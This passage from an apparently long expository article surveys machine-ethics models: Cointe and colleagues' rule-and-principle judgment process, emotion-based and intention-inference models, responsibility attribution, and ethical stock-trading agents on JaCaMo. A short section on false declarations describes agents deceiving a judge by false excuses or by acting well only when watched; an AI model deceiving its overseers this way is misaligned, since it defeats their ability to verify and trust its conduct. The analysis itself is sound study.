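Under Robin's rules, an action is moral when it is generous and its recipient is poor. The solver concludes that giving to Paul is moral and that taxing him is immoral. Stealing from Prince John is not generous, but none of Robin's rules makes it immoral, and the model does not automatically treat an action as immoral for lacking a virtue.

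Robin has 11 possible actions and six principles, which Cointe and colleagues call "naive". Boissier and colleagues explain the principles in their 2017 survey of the project's models. The table lists the highest-ranked principle first.

| Principle | Passes a possible action if it is | Robin's actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| perfAct | moral and desired, and neither immoral nor undesired | None |
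| dutNR | moral but not desired, and not immoral | Give to Paul |
| desNR | desired and not immoral | Steal from Prince John; steal from Peter; court Marian |
| dutFst | moral and not immoral | Give to Paul |
| nR | neither immoral nor undesired | All 11 |
| desFst | not undesired | Steal from Prince John; steal from Peter; court Marian |

perfAct needs double tests, such as "moral" and "not immoral", because one action can fall under two conflicting rules. The description of desFst does not quite match its results. For example, Robin has no objection to waiting, yet waiting fails desFst. The results fit a simpler test that requires an action to be possible and desired.

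The judgment rule discards an action if another action satisfies a principle that Robin ranks higher. Robin's highest principle requires a perfect act, but no action qualifies because Robin desires nothing that is also moral. Only giving to Paul satisfies the next principle, dutNR, so that is the right action. According to Boissier and colleagues, Robin prefers a perfect act first, then one that leaves no regrets about morals or desires, then one that simply satisfies morals.

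Robin's choice here depends on how he ranks the principles. If he put desNR above dutNR but kept the same beliefs, values and moral rules, robbing Prince John, robbing Peter and courting Marian would tie as his best action, because all three satisfy exactly the same principles. The same tie would occur under his original ranking if Paul were not there, and a lexicographic tie-break would not resolve it.

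Under these definitions, a designer could delete dutFst without changing Robin's behavior. A moral action that is not immoral satisfies desNR if Robin desires it and dutNR if he does not, and both principles rank above dutFst. This redundancy is easy to overlook when six principles have overlapping conditions.

### What one action at a time leaves out

In the program, Robin Hood steals because he desires to and gives because giving is moral, but he does not steal in order to give, as he does in the legend. Cointe and colleagues restricted the model to immediate actions for simplicity, so an agent cannot justify a theft by the gift it makes possible. The 2017 article suggests a partial remedy, in which an action becomes desirable because its consequences make another desirable action possible. This would let Robin want to steal in order to give, but it would not make the theft moral.

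Longer sequences matter because one action can change what an agent can do and wants to do next. In the code, giving to Paul makes Paul rich and Robin poor. If a program carried those results into the next step, Robin could no longer give to anyone and would want to steal from Paul.

The model also has no degrees of desire, capability or rightness, though a designer can use graded moral valuations such as "quite good". In the fugitive's case, under P2, helping a murderer and telling a lie each count as one broken rule. Ross would have asked which duty was weightier. B can only rank whole principles, and no principle in the example compares one broken rule with another.

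B also cannot take probability into account. In the 2017 version, B knows that refusing means death. Cointe and colleagues did not try adding uncertainty about consequences, so if C were probably bluffing, B would still have to believe either that the threat was real or that it was not.

They acknowledge that the principles need more precise definitions to capture the range of philosophical theories. The doctrine of double effect, for example, depends on what the agent intends and on whether harm is a means or a side effect. The model describes the conditions and consequences of actions but not what causes what, and the 2017 article names causal reasoning as a useful extension. Without it, a designer has to supply the verdicts on double effect from outside the model, as in the 2016 table.

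### The case for leaving out emotions

Unlike these other gaps, the absence of emotions is deliberate. Cointe and colleagues want an agent to justify its behavior by its moral values, rules and principles, so that someone can check that behavior against a code of conduct. In the 2017 article, they also want to verify a decision afterward by examining the agent's reasoning, not a simulation of its feelings. They do not aim to imitate human moral reasoning, which they regard as both rational and intuitive.

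Other models had included emotions. Boissier and colleagues describe an architecture by Helder Coelho, António Carlos da Rocha Costa and Paulo Trigo that combines deliberate moral reasoning with a faster reactive level and uses emotions like weights to influence behavior. In 2013, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo proposed an agent that chooses its plans by the emotions it expects to feel. Cointe and colleagues argue directly against this approach.

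In that model, each value has an importance, a degree to which society shares it, and conditions that violate it. When a violation occurs, the value is "at stake" and the agent may adopt the moral goal of restoring it. The agent then scores each plan:

```
utility = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)
```

Joy comes from personal goals that the plan would achieve, and distress from those it would block. Pride comes from values it would restore, and self-reproach from values it would violate. The agent calculates each emotion by adding up the importance of the goals or values concerned, multiplying by the plan's chance of success and dividing by its cost. For values, it also adds the degree to which society shares them.

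In the paper's example, Max wants a chocolate candy that belongs to Mary. He can steal it, which violates honesty, or ask for it, which violates nothing, but Mary may refuse. Suppose the candy has an importance of 1, honesty has an importance of 0.5 and a social degree of 0.3, and both plans cost 1. Stealing with a 90% chance of success scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.18. Asking with a 50% chance scores 0.5, so Max asks. If the chance that Mary agrees falls to 10%, asking scores 0.1, so Max steals the candy.

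Battaglino and colleagues intend this, because they want believable characters for stories, training and virtual companionship, and a believable Max sometimes gives in to temptation. They had not yet implemented the model or tested its equations against human behavior. The formula multiplies self-reproach by the chance of success, which looks doubtful even as psychology, because Max then expects to feel little guilt about a theft that will probably fail, although trying it is just as dishonest.

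Cointe and colleagues object that values in this approach are only sources of emotion. They want an agent that can distinguish its desires from its moral motivations and explain how it reconciled them. The objection is partly unfair, since Battaglino and colleagues store values separately from personal goals, and values create moral goals before the agent calculates any emotion. But the final score combines values and personal goals, so a slightly better candy can change Max's decision. A log of his calculation would show that he violated honesty but would contain no principle about when a desire may override it. Robin's log would contain such a principle, because he ranks dutNR above desNR.

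In the emotional model, Max can feel remorse after acting, and he can feel admiration or reproach for other agents. The judgment process, by contrast, has no equivalent of the compunction that Ross described. It can record that a right action was also immoral, but the record doesn't affect what the agent does next.

A stronger objection is that agents cannot make reliable moral judgments without emotional engagement. Battaglino and colleagues quote the philosopher Susan Stark, who reports this argument. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) similarly argues that Smith's imagined neutral observer cannot merely follow one set of moral rules and needs to understand emotions to have true sympathy. If this is right, an agent like B might apply its rules correctly and still miss what matters about A's fear. But B does not need to have emotions itself to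 understand A's fear. A designer could add "A is terrified" to B's beliefs and write rules about it, although someone would have to foresee which feelings mattered.

Copying human susceptibility to temptation may also be unwise. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of individual replies, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson write that machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They consider this an advantage because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically. By that standard, Max would be a bad model for a care robot, however convincing he is as a character.

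Recent work on language models gives some support to the worry about emotion. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a narrator's feelings to a moral situation without changing the action. In its opening example, pride and fear move a model's rating of the same situation in opposite directions on a seven-point scale of acceptability. The emotion is the narrator's rather than the judge's, so the result is not direct evidence against agents like Max, but it does show that a verdict can shift for a reason that has no bearing on the act. In the judgment process of Cointe and colleagues, a narrator's pride could change the verdict only through an explicit belief, desire, rule or principle, which an auditor could find and question.

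## Judging another agent with incomplete knowledge

To judge another agent, an agent runs the same ethical judgment process that it uses for its own decisions. The other agent's act counts as moral if it is in the resulting set of moral actions, and as right if it is in the set of right actions. Both verdicts depend on whose beliefs, values and principles the judging agent uses. Cointe and colleagues compare this to theory of mind, the human ability to put oneself in another person's place. Where the judging agent lacks information about the other agent, it uses its own beliefs and ethics.

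### Whose beliefs and whose ethics

Cointe and colleagues distinguish blind, partially informed and fully informed judgment. Partially informed judgment has three forms, depending on what the judge has learned. In the table, the "actor" is the agent whose action is being judged.

| Judgment | Beliefs and desires | Theory of the good | Theory of the right | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
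| Blind | Judge's | Judge's | Judge's | Would this act be right for me, as I see things? |
| Partial: situation known | Actor's | Judge's | Judge's | Is it right by my ethics, given what the actor believed and wanted? |
| Partial: theory of the good known | Either | Actor's | Judge's | Is it moral by the actor's own values and rules? |
| Partial: theory of the right known | Either | Either | Actor's | How would the actor's principles settle this case? |
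| Full | Actor's | Actor's | Actor's | Does the act fit the actor's own ethics? |

Blind judgment suits agents that cannot communicate or do not want to. A judge that knows the actor's theory of the good can take special duties into account. For example, a person can judge a physician by the medical code without belonging to the profession. This kind of judgment also requires a list of the actions open to the actor, because moral rules can name specific actions.

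A judge that knows the actor's theory of the right can apply both its own principles and the actor's to the same case and compare the results. If both select the same actions, the two theories agree in this situation, though they may disagree in others. The judge can also use the actor's principles to predict how the actor would judge the judge's behavior.

Fully informed judgment requires access to all of the actor's internal states and knowledge. In their 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues suggest using it to check whether an agent follows an ethics it has publicly declared. They do not specify how the judge gets any of this information, which might come from common knowledge, messages or inference.

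### My ethics or the actor's own

An agent's action can be right by its own ethics and wrong by the judge's, or the reverse. Suppose the Robin Hood program also included a Sheriff of Nottingham whose only moral rule forbids theft and whose principles never let a desire override that rule. If he wants to tax Paul, who is poor, he can do so without breaking his own ethics, but Robin's rules make the tax immoral. If the sheriff instead robs Prince John when nobody is poor, he breaks his only rule, but Robin would judge the theft to be a right act because Robin wants to rob the rich and has no moral rule against it.

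The two verdicts serve different purposes. Robin needs to judge the sheriff by Robin's own ethics if he wants a partner whose conduct he can approve of, and by the sheriff's ethics if he wants to know whether the sheriff keeps to his stated principles. The second test can be too easy to pass. The 2017 article describes a "hedonic" agent with no moral rules, whose only principle is to satisfy its desires. A fully informed judge would find that such an agent lives up to its ethics whenever it does what it wants.

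A judge can also apply the actor's ethics to the judge's own view of the facts, which helps distinguish mistakes from hypocrisy. If an act is consistent with the actor's ethics given the actor's beliefs but not given the judge's, the two disagree about the facts, and one of them is mistaken. If the act is wrong by the actor's ethics even given the actor's beliefs, the actor has broken its own principles.

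### Robin Hood judges Little John

Cointe and colleagues test their model by having one agent, Robin, judge another agent's gift. Robin's program receives one new fact, that Little John has given to Peter. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent, so his right action is to give to Paul. He counts Peter among the rich people he would like to rob. Because giving to Peter is not among Robin's right actions, he judges Little John unethical.

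Little John, however, believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. The programmers replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's but keep Robin's rules and principles, including the rule that generosity to the poor is moral. Giving to Peter is then the right action, so Robin now judges Little John ethical.

The new verdict does not settle whether Peter is poor. If Robin is correct about Peter's wealth, Little John gave to the wrong man but acted well given what he believed. Ross distinguishes whether an act is right from whether the agent is to blame, so he would not blame Little John for the gift.

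For full judgment, the programmers replace Robin's beliefs, desires and knowledge bases with Little John's. Robin can then reproduce Little John's whole judgment process and compare the resulting verdict with his own on the same act. This small demonstration shows that a verdict can depend on a single belief, but because the programmers supply Little John's beliefs by hand, it does not show that Robin could have discovered that belief.

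### "Not what I would do"

The blind verdict comes from two rules in answer set programming. Under the first, another agent is ethical if it has done something that would be a right action for the judge. Under the second, it is unethical if it has done anything and the program cannot derive that it is ethical. There is no neutral verdict for an agent that has acted, so the judge deems an agent unethical if none of its actions are ones the judge would take.

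Robin's principles make finer distinctions than this. Giving to Peter satisfies his principle nR, which accepts any possible act that is neither immoral nor undesired. But an act is right only if it satisfies the highest-ranked principle that any act can satisfy, and for Robin the only such act is giving to Paul. By this standard, anyone who does something else is unethical, including a man who robs Prince John, which Robin himself would like to do.

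The rules also ignore differences in what agents can do. If Little John were penniless and waited, Robin would condemn him for failing to make a gift he could not afford. Robin can also never approve of a gift to himself, because the program compares the gift with Robin's own options, and nobody can give to himself.

Another problem is that the verdict applies to the agent rather than the act, so one approved act is enough to make an agent "ethical", whatever else it does. If Little John gives to Paul and also robs Marian, the gift satisfies the first rule. The second rule then cannot apply, and Little John is judged "ethical".

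These faults come mostly from the code. In the model's definition, the judge checks separately whether an act is moral and whether it is right, but the code checks only whether it is right. A better program would give a verdict on each act and call an act wrong only if one of the judge's moral rules forbids it. This would clear Little John's gift to Peter. It would also clear his robbery of Marian, because the demonstration gives Robin no rule against stealing, so a more tolerant judge would need a more complete set of moral rules.

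### Shared words

The agents share a vocabulary, so they can name the same values and rate acts on the same scale, but each agent has its own value supports. For example, two agents may both value honesty while only one counts silence as a lie. A judge that compared only the names of their values would miss this difference. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that agents might need several vocabularies, but leave this for later work.

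The judge must also understand the words in the actor's beliefs. When Robin borrows Little John's belief that Peter is poor, he assumes that Little John means the same thing by "poor" as he does. They might agree about how much money Peter has and still disagree about whether he is poor. Robin would then mistake a difference in standards for a difference in beliefs.

Even with a common language, it is hard to compare two theories of the good. Cointe and colleagues propose that the judge check that the other agent's values and rules have the same definitions as its own, or at least do not contradict them. The weaker test is easy to pass. Robin has no moral rule about theft, so his rules would not contradict those of a sheriff who condemned all theft, even though the two would disagree about stealing Prince John's gold.

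### False declarations

An agent can deceive a judge that relies on what the agent says about its own ethics or beliefs. Suppose Little John knew that Peter was rich and gave him money as a bribe. He could get Robin to reverse the verdict just by saying "I thought he was poor." Robin cannot disprove this from the gift alone, but he could look for other acts that suggest otherwise, such as Little John asking Peter for a loan the next day.

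A declaration of ethics made in advance is harder to exploit than an excuse made afterward, because the agent does not yet know which acts it will need to explain. But the agent can still choose what to declare. It will rarely violate a permissive ethics, though others may not want to deal with an agent that declares one. Declaring a strict ethics makes the agent look like a better partner but leaves it with more violations to hide. A judge should therefore check both whether the declared ethics is acceptable and whether the agent follows it.

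Knowledge of a judge's ethics can also help a deceiver. An agent that can predict how Robin will judge its acts can give to the poor when Robin is watching and rob them when he is not. Robin could not detect the deception by judging only the acts he sees, even with complete information about the declared ethics.

### What one act reveals

Even without deception, several ethics usually fit the same act. Little John may have given to Peter because he values generosity, because he wants his friend to be rich, or because he does whatever he feels like.

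The Robin Hood program makes it possible to count some of the alternatives. Suppose an onlooker sees Robin give to Paul and knows everything about him except how he ranks his six principles. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible rankings. No available act satisfies the principle perfAct, so the highest-ranked of the other five determines what is right:

| Highest-ranked of the five | Rankings | Right acts |
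|---|---|---|
| dutNR or dutFst (morality) | 288 | Give to Paul |
| desNR or desFst (desire) | 288 | Rob Prince John, rob Peter or court Marian |
| nR (anything neither immoral nor undesired) | 144 | All 11 possible acts |

The gift rules out the 288 rankings that put desire first. The remaining 432, or 60% of the total, all permit it.

The onlooker can use probability to narrow this down further. If every ranking is equally likely at the start and an agent picks at random among its right acts, the chance of seeing the gift is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/11, or about 0.418. The rankings that put morality first account for 0.4 of this, so after one gift the onlooker can be about 96% confident that Robin has one of them. More gifts to Paul would raise that figure but would never distinguish among these 288 rankings, because they all lead to the same act. To learn more, the onlooker has to watch Robin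 in a different situation, such as a day when nobody is poor.

This calculation assumes that the onlooker already knows Robin's beliefs, desires and moral rules. With those unknown as well, many more explanations fit.

### Inferring beliefs

One way to fill in a missing belief is abduction, reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would explain it. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a test of language models on a cooperative card game, connects abduction with inferring the reasons behind other players' moves. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. If the white stack needs a 2 next and a teammate points out your only white card, you can guess that it is the 2, because otherwise the hint would have been wasted.

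A BDI agent written in a language such as Jason can reason in a similar way, because it stores its beliefs as separate facts. Robin would set his own beliefs aside and load those he thinks Little John has. He would then look for the missing fact that would make giving to Peter a right action. The moral rule requires the recipient to be poor, so that fact is "Peter is poor". Robin would check this explanation against what he knows of Little John's situation and reject it if Little John had just counted Peter's gold.

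The inferred belief is enough to excuse the gift, but Little John also believes that Paul is rich. Robin does not need to know this to explain the gift, because if both men were poor, giving to either would be right.

This method works only if Robin assumes that Little John shares his ethics. Hanabi players can make a similar assumption because they all want the same score. If Robin assumes this about everyone, he can explain away almost any misconduct by supposing a suitable false belief, such as that a thief who robbed Paul thought Paul was rich. He could instead hold the thief's beliefs fixed and infer a difference in ethics, but he cannot determine from one act which explanation is right.

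A 2016 proposal by da Rocha Costa went further toward inferring ethics. Cointe and colleagues reported in 2017 that it had agents learn about another agent's morals by observing its behavior, and treat judgments and blame as beliefs they could reason about. Nobody had implemented a working version by then.

### Inferring intentions and norms

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that infers intentions, desires and norms together. It represents a decision as an influence diagram, a network that links the agent's choices to their outcomes and to how much the agent values those outcomes. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected value. To test whether the agent intended an outcome, the model removes it from the diagram and recalculates the best plan. The outcome counts as intended if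 the plan changes and as a side effect if it doesn't.

A trolley is heading for five people, and an agent diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. The agent would have diverted the trolley even if the side track had been empty, so the death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. Diverting the trolley would be pointless without the collision, so the agent intended to hit the man. The model still treats the man's death as unintended, because the agent would have diverted the trolley even if the man would have survived the collision.

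An agent with this kind of causal model could work out part of the verdict on double effect itself, whereas in Cointe and colleagues' judgment process the designer has to supply it.

An observer rarely knows what the agent values, so the model starts with probabilities for the agent's possible desires and norms. It randomly draws a set of desires and one of two norms, either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count more. It then works out what an agent with those desires and that norm would do, and discards the draw if the result differs from the observed act. The remaining draws show which motives are likely.

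Suppose the agent diverts the trolley away from two strangers, killing his own brother. He may believe that all lives count equally, or he may have wanted his brother dead. The model rates the first explanation as more likely because its starting assumption is that few people want to kill. An observer who starts out believing that many people want to kill could reach the opposite conclusion from the same act.

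Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the trolley dilemma, varying the number of people on each track and whether one of them was the agent's brother. The participants judged whether diverting the trolley was permissible, what the agent intended and which norm he believed in. The model's predictions correlated with their average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. In the five-parameter version, an agent who favors loved ones values a brother as much as 30 strangers.

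This is strong evidence about how people interpret such acts, but it doesn't show whether they interpret them correctly, because the man at the switch is fictional and has no real intentions to check against. The model is also limited to two candidate norms. A judge in an open system would need a much longer list of norms, and could not infer an ethics missing from it.

### Responsibility under orders

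Little John might also have given to Peter because someone forced him to. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, built a program that assigns responsibility in such cases. It follows psychological theories in which people attribute blame by considering who caused an outcome, whether they foresaw and intended it, and whether anyone coerced them. The program infers these factors from what agents do and what they say to one another.

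In a military training example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads ahead. The sergeant objects that this will split the unit and proposes sending only one. The lieutenant repeats the order. The sergeant passes it to a squad leader, who carries it out, and the unit splits.

The program starts with the squad leader, who directly caused the split. He accepted an order from a superior and had no other way to carry it out, so the program shifts responsibility to the sergeant. The sergeant had shown that he did not want to send two squads, so the program shifts responsibility again, to the lieutenant, whom nobody coerced. The lieutenant knew about the one-squad option and rejected it. Since the split is what distinguishes the two options, the program infers that he intended it and assigns him a high degree of responsibility. The inference about his intent is questionable, because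 he may have wanted stronger support for the other unit and accepted the split as a consequence.

If a superior leaves a subordinate a choice, the program treats an effect as coerced only if every option would produce it. The subordinate is responsible for the other effects. Blame is the degree of responsibility multiplied by how bad the outcome is.

Mao and Gratch compared the program's intermediate conclusions with the answers of 48 people, 30 for each of four stories about a company program that harms the environment. Average agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.732. The participants also rated blame from 1 to 6. In three of the stories, both executives know about the harm:

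| What happens | Chairman's blame | Vice president's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman orders the program; vice president says "Ok" | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| Vice president first proposes a harmless alternative | 5.63 | 3.23 |
| Chairman lets the vice president choose | 4.13 | 5.20 |

In the last story, the program shifts all the blame from the chairman to the vice president, but people divided it between the two and still gave the chairman a good deal.

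A second experiment, with 27 people, compared the program with a formula by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. The formula defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what it knew when it acted.

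The experiment used a scenario with a firing squad of ten, in which one marksman has live bullets and nobody knows who. Nineteen of the 27 participants blamed all ten marksmen, and both models gave the same result. When a commander gave the order, most people blamed only the commander. Mao and Gratch's program matched them, but the formula also assigned blame to the marksmen because it ignores coercion. When the marksmen could choose blanks, people were divided. Some blamed only those who chose live bullets, which was also the program's result, and others blamed the commander too. The comparison favors the program somewhat, since Mao and Gratch designed the variations around coercion and intention, which the formula leaves out.

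More recent work applies the same theories to language models. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats responsibility and blame as separate tasks and labels the intermediate judgments, such as whether an agent foresaw the outcome or acted under coercion. These labels can show whether a model that reaches the usual verdict does so for the usual reasons.

For agents that have to judge strangers, the main weakness of Mao and Gratch's program is that it assumes speakers tell the truth. A sergeant who secretly wanted the unit to split could therefore clear himself by objecting for show. An objection is not always necessary, because the program infers coercion when an agent accepts a superior's order and nothing suggests that the agent was willing. In the first story in the table, 8 of the 30 participants disagreed with that inference, and half of those 8 pointed to the vice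 president's "Ok", where they expected her to argue.

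## Ethical traders on the JaCaMo platform

Cointe and colleagues also built their judgment process into traders on a simulated stock market, where agents must decide repeatedly as prices change. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes the first version, and a 2017 article by Cointe and colleagues describes a larger one. Finance suited them because investors already hold many different ethics, and their slides for the 2016 paper mention Islamic, ecological and "responsible" investment. How ethical a fund is, unlike its returns, depends partly on the observer's values.

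### Agents and artifacts

JaCaMo combines three existing tools, as Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2013) explain in *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo*. Jason is a language for programming BDI agents, CArtAgO provides the environment they share, and Moise describes the organizations they belong to.

The environment consists of artifacts, which are shared objects such as a clock, a database or a market. *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2019) describes how agents use them. Each artifact has observable properties and operations. When an agent focuses on an artifact, it gains a belief about each property, and the platform updates that belief whenever the property changes. The programmer writes plans, each with a triggering event, the conditions under which it applies and the steps to take. A simple trader might have a plan to place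 an order when a price changes, provided the trader has enough cash.

Agents exchange messages rather than operate one another in this way, and each agent decides what to do about the messages it receives. Moise adds roles and norms, such as an obligation for any agent in a certain role to achieve a certain goal.

In the simulation, the traders are Jason agents and the market is a CArtAgO artifact. Cointe and colleagues do not mention using Moise, so the only duties on the traders are those in their own programs. In the slides, they argue that ethics belongs in these programs because a marketplace only executes orders and broadcasts information. But real exchanges also ban some kinds of conduct. A designer could write such bans as Moise norms and keep them separate from each trader's ethics.

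### Prices and orders

A trader can place an order to buy or sell, either at a limit price or at the current price, and can cancel an order that the market has not yet executed. The market keeps waiting orders in an order book, sorted by price, with offers to buy (bids) on one side and offers to sell (asks) on the other. A new order that matches nothing joins the book. If it matches an order on the other side, the market executes both as far as it can and keeps the remainder of the larger one.

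Suppose the best bid is for 8 shares at price p and the best ask is for 6 shares at p + 1. A trader then offers 13 shares at p. The market sells 8 to the buyer and lists the other 5 as an ask at p. The best bid is now the next highest, at p − 1.

Every minute, the traders also receive statistics about each stock. In the 2016 version, these include its average price over the last 20 minutes and the last 40. They also receive two Bollinger bands, which lie two standard deviations above and below the 20-minute average. Prices rarely leave the bands, so a trader can treat a price outside them as a sign that the trend is about to reverse.

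These figures determine which trades an agent desires:

| Current price | 20-minute average above the 40-minute one | 20-minute average below the 40-minute one |
|---|---|---|
| Between the bands | Buy | Sell |
| Outside the bands | Sell | Buy |

Suppose the 20-minute average is €50.00, the 40-minute average is €49.70 and the standard deviation is €0.40. The bands are then at €49.20 and €50.80. The agent wants to buy when the price is €50.30 and to sell when it is €51.00. Cointe and colleagues chose this simple textbook strategy because they were not trying to show that their traders invest well.

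The market has three kinds of agents. Random agents place orders at random prices and volumes, each in a single stock, to imitate the noise of a real market. Zero-ethics agents follow only the strategy in the table. Ethical agents use the same strategy to work out what they desire, then run the judgment process to decide what to do. A "hedonic" agent, whose only principle is desire, would make the same trades as a zero-ethics agent, but it would still evaluate each trade and explicitly believe that the trade is neither moral nor immoral.

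### An environmental ethics in code

Ethical agents start with beliefs about the companies on the market. They believe that EDF, the French national energy company, produces nuclear power, and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has a label from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). They also have a small hierarchy of values, in which the general value "environment" has three subvalues: promoting renewable energy, reporting on environmental impact, and fighting climate change.

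Value supports link these values to trades. In Jason, the sign "~" marks an explicit negation, so the first support below means that buying the stock of a nuclear power producer betrays the promotion of renewable energy.

```
~valueSupport(buy(Asset,_,_,_), "promote_renewable_energy") :-
    activity(Asset,"nuclear_energy_production").
valueSupport(buy(Asset,_,_,_), "fight_climate_change") :-
    activity(Asset,"nuclear_energy_production").
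valueSupport(sell(Asset,_,_,_), "environmental_reporting") :-
    label(Asset,"FSC").
```

A moral rule then makes any trade moral if it supports "environment" or one of its subvalues. The printed code is only a sample. It has no rule that makes a trade immoral and no support for buying Legrand, but the accompanying text applies the supports to trading in general and gives these results:

| Trade in | Promotes | Betrays | Valuation |
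|---|---|---|---|
| Legrand | Environmental reporting | Nothing | Moral |
| EDF | Fight against climate change | Promotion of renewable energy | Moral and immoral |
| Accor or AB Science | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

The double valuation of EDF reflects a disagreement among environmentalists, because nuclear power emits little carbon but is not renewable. In their 2017 slides, Cointe and colleagues ask whether the manager of a green fund should invest in a company that runs nuclear plants. The answer depends on what counts as green, how the manager's moral rules rate each action, and which principles settle the conflict. A trader without the subvalue about renewable energy would rate EDF as highly as Legrand.

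Some of the settings are crude. The FSC label concerns wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, so it is weak evidence about a maker of electrical equipment. Buying and selling Legrand stock also count as equally moral, although an investor who admired the company would presumably want to keep the stock.

The ethics in this example covers only what the agents trade. Cointe and colleagues distinguish this "asset policy" from a "market policy" about how to trade, which might forbid manipulating prices or require dealing with certain partners. They show that their format can express such rules. Under one value support, buying a stock whose volatility is above a set limit betrays carefulness. One moral rule forbids selling more shares than buyers will take at prices down to 5% below the moving average, presumably to stop a large sale from pushing the price down. Cointe and colleagues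 do not report using either rule in the simulation.

### One decision to buy

The 2016 traders have three principles that resemble Robin Hood's. Each accepts only possible actions, and the traders rank them in this order:

- perfectAct: desired, moral and not immoral.
- desireNR: desired and not immoral.
- dutyNR: moral, not immoral and not undesired.

If no trade is both moral and desired, these traders prefer a desired trade that is morally neutral to a moral one they do not desire. Robin Hood, by contrast, put duty above desire whenever no action satisfied both. The code treats a trade as "not immoral" whenever the program cannot derive that it is immoral, so a trader may buy stock in a company it has no information about.

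If a trader has cash and all four stocks are rising with their prices between the bands, it desires to buy any of them.

| Purchase | perfectAct | desireNR | dutyNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legrand | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| Accor | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| AB Science | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| EDF | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The trader buys Legrand, the only purchase that satisfies its highest principle. Buying EDF satisfies none of the principles because each of them excludes immoral actions. A trade is immoral if it breaks even one moral rule, even when it also helps against climate change, so a trader cannot decide that the climate matters more than renewable energy.

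The trading strategy always favors either buying or selling a stock. The trader therefore lacks a desired trade in Legrand only when it cannot carry out the trade the strategy favors. If Legrand is falling and the trader has no Legrand shares left to sell, it turns to desireNR and may buy Accor. If Legrand is rising but the trader has run out of cash, it may sell Accor to raise money for Legrand. It cannot raise money by selling EDF, because its ethics forbids both buying and selling EDF. A green trader that starts with EDF shares must therefore keep them, whereas a human investor with the same objection to nuclear power would probably sell them.

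### Two versions of the judgment rule

To pick the right action, the program must discard actions when a better one is available. The Robin Hood program had a rule for this, which Boissier and colleagues reprinted unchanged in April 2017. In the notation of the trading program, it reads:

```
existBetter(PE1,X) :-
    ethPrinciple(PE1,X) &
    tPrefEthics(PE2,PE1) &
    ethPrinciple(PE2,Y).
```

X and Y are actions, and PE1 and PE2 are principles. Something better than X exists under PE1 if X satisfies PE1 and some action Y satisfies a principle PE2 that the agent prefers to PE1. An action is right if it satisfies some principle for which nothing better exists. Buying Accor is not right because it satisfies only desireNR, and buying Legrand satisfies perfectAct, which the agent prefers.

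The version that Cointe and colleagues print in their 2017 article on the traders has the same conditions and adds one more at the end:

```
not ethPrinciple(PE1,Y)
```

Now Y counts as better only if it fails the lower principle. Buying Legrand satisfies perfectAct, but it also satisfies desireNR, so it no longer rules out buying Accor. No other action can rule it out through perfectAct either, because perfectAct is desireNR plus the requirement that the action be moral, so any action that satisfies perfectAct also satisfies desireNR. On this reading of the printed code, buying Accor and buying Legrand are both right, and ranking perfectAct above desireNR makes no difference to a trade like Accor.

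The 2017 traders also rank a principle called "aristotelian" above perfectAct. Cointe and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, and their 2017 slides associate Aristotle with seeking the lesser evil. The article does not include the principle's code. If the principle approved an action that fails desireNR, such as a moral trade the agent does not desire, that action would rule out buying Accor even under the new rule, but buying Legrand still would not rule it out.

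The extra condition may be a slip. If it read "not ethPrinciple(PE2,X)" instead, the rule would discard X when another action satisfies a preferred principle that X fails. That would rule out Accor and keep Legrand, which matches the article's statement that the agent compares actions in lexicographic order. Even with this change, if two actions satisfy the top principle and only one satisfies the next, the rule would count both as right, whereas a full lexicographic comparison would choose between them.

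The program that produced the results may differ from the printed extract. ETHICAA offers a version of the simulator for download, so a reader could test it with the purchase of Accor.

### The two runs

The 2016 run had ten random agents per stock, eight zero-ethics agents and two ethical agents. Cointe and colleagues chose these numbers to create enough trading opportunities without overloading a laptop. The 2017 experiment had 50 random agents, ten zero-ethics agents and ten ethical agents, who traded four stocks in ten simulations of 30 minutes each. In both, every agent began with a random portfolio worth about €500.

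In 2016, Cointe and colleagues plotted the portfolio of one ethical agent. They describe it as fairly representative of the others, but the experiment had only two ethical agents. The number of EDF shares never changed. The agent held Legrand for long periods, and traded other stocks when it desired to and no moral trade was possible. Trading volume rose when the two moving averages crossed, because every agent using the strategy switches between buying and selling at that point.

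For 2017, they also give the total number of transactions over the ten simulations. The last column is recomputed from their counts:

| Stock | Purchases | Sales | Total | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 | 12,170 | 23.2% |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 | 15,014 | 28.6% |
| EDF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
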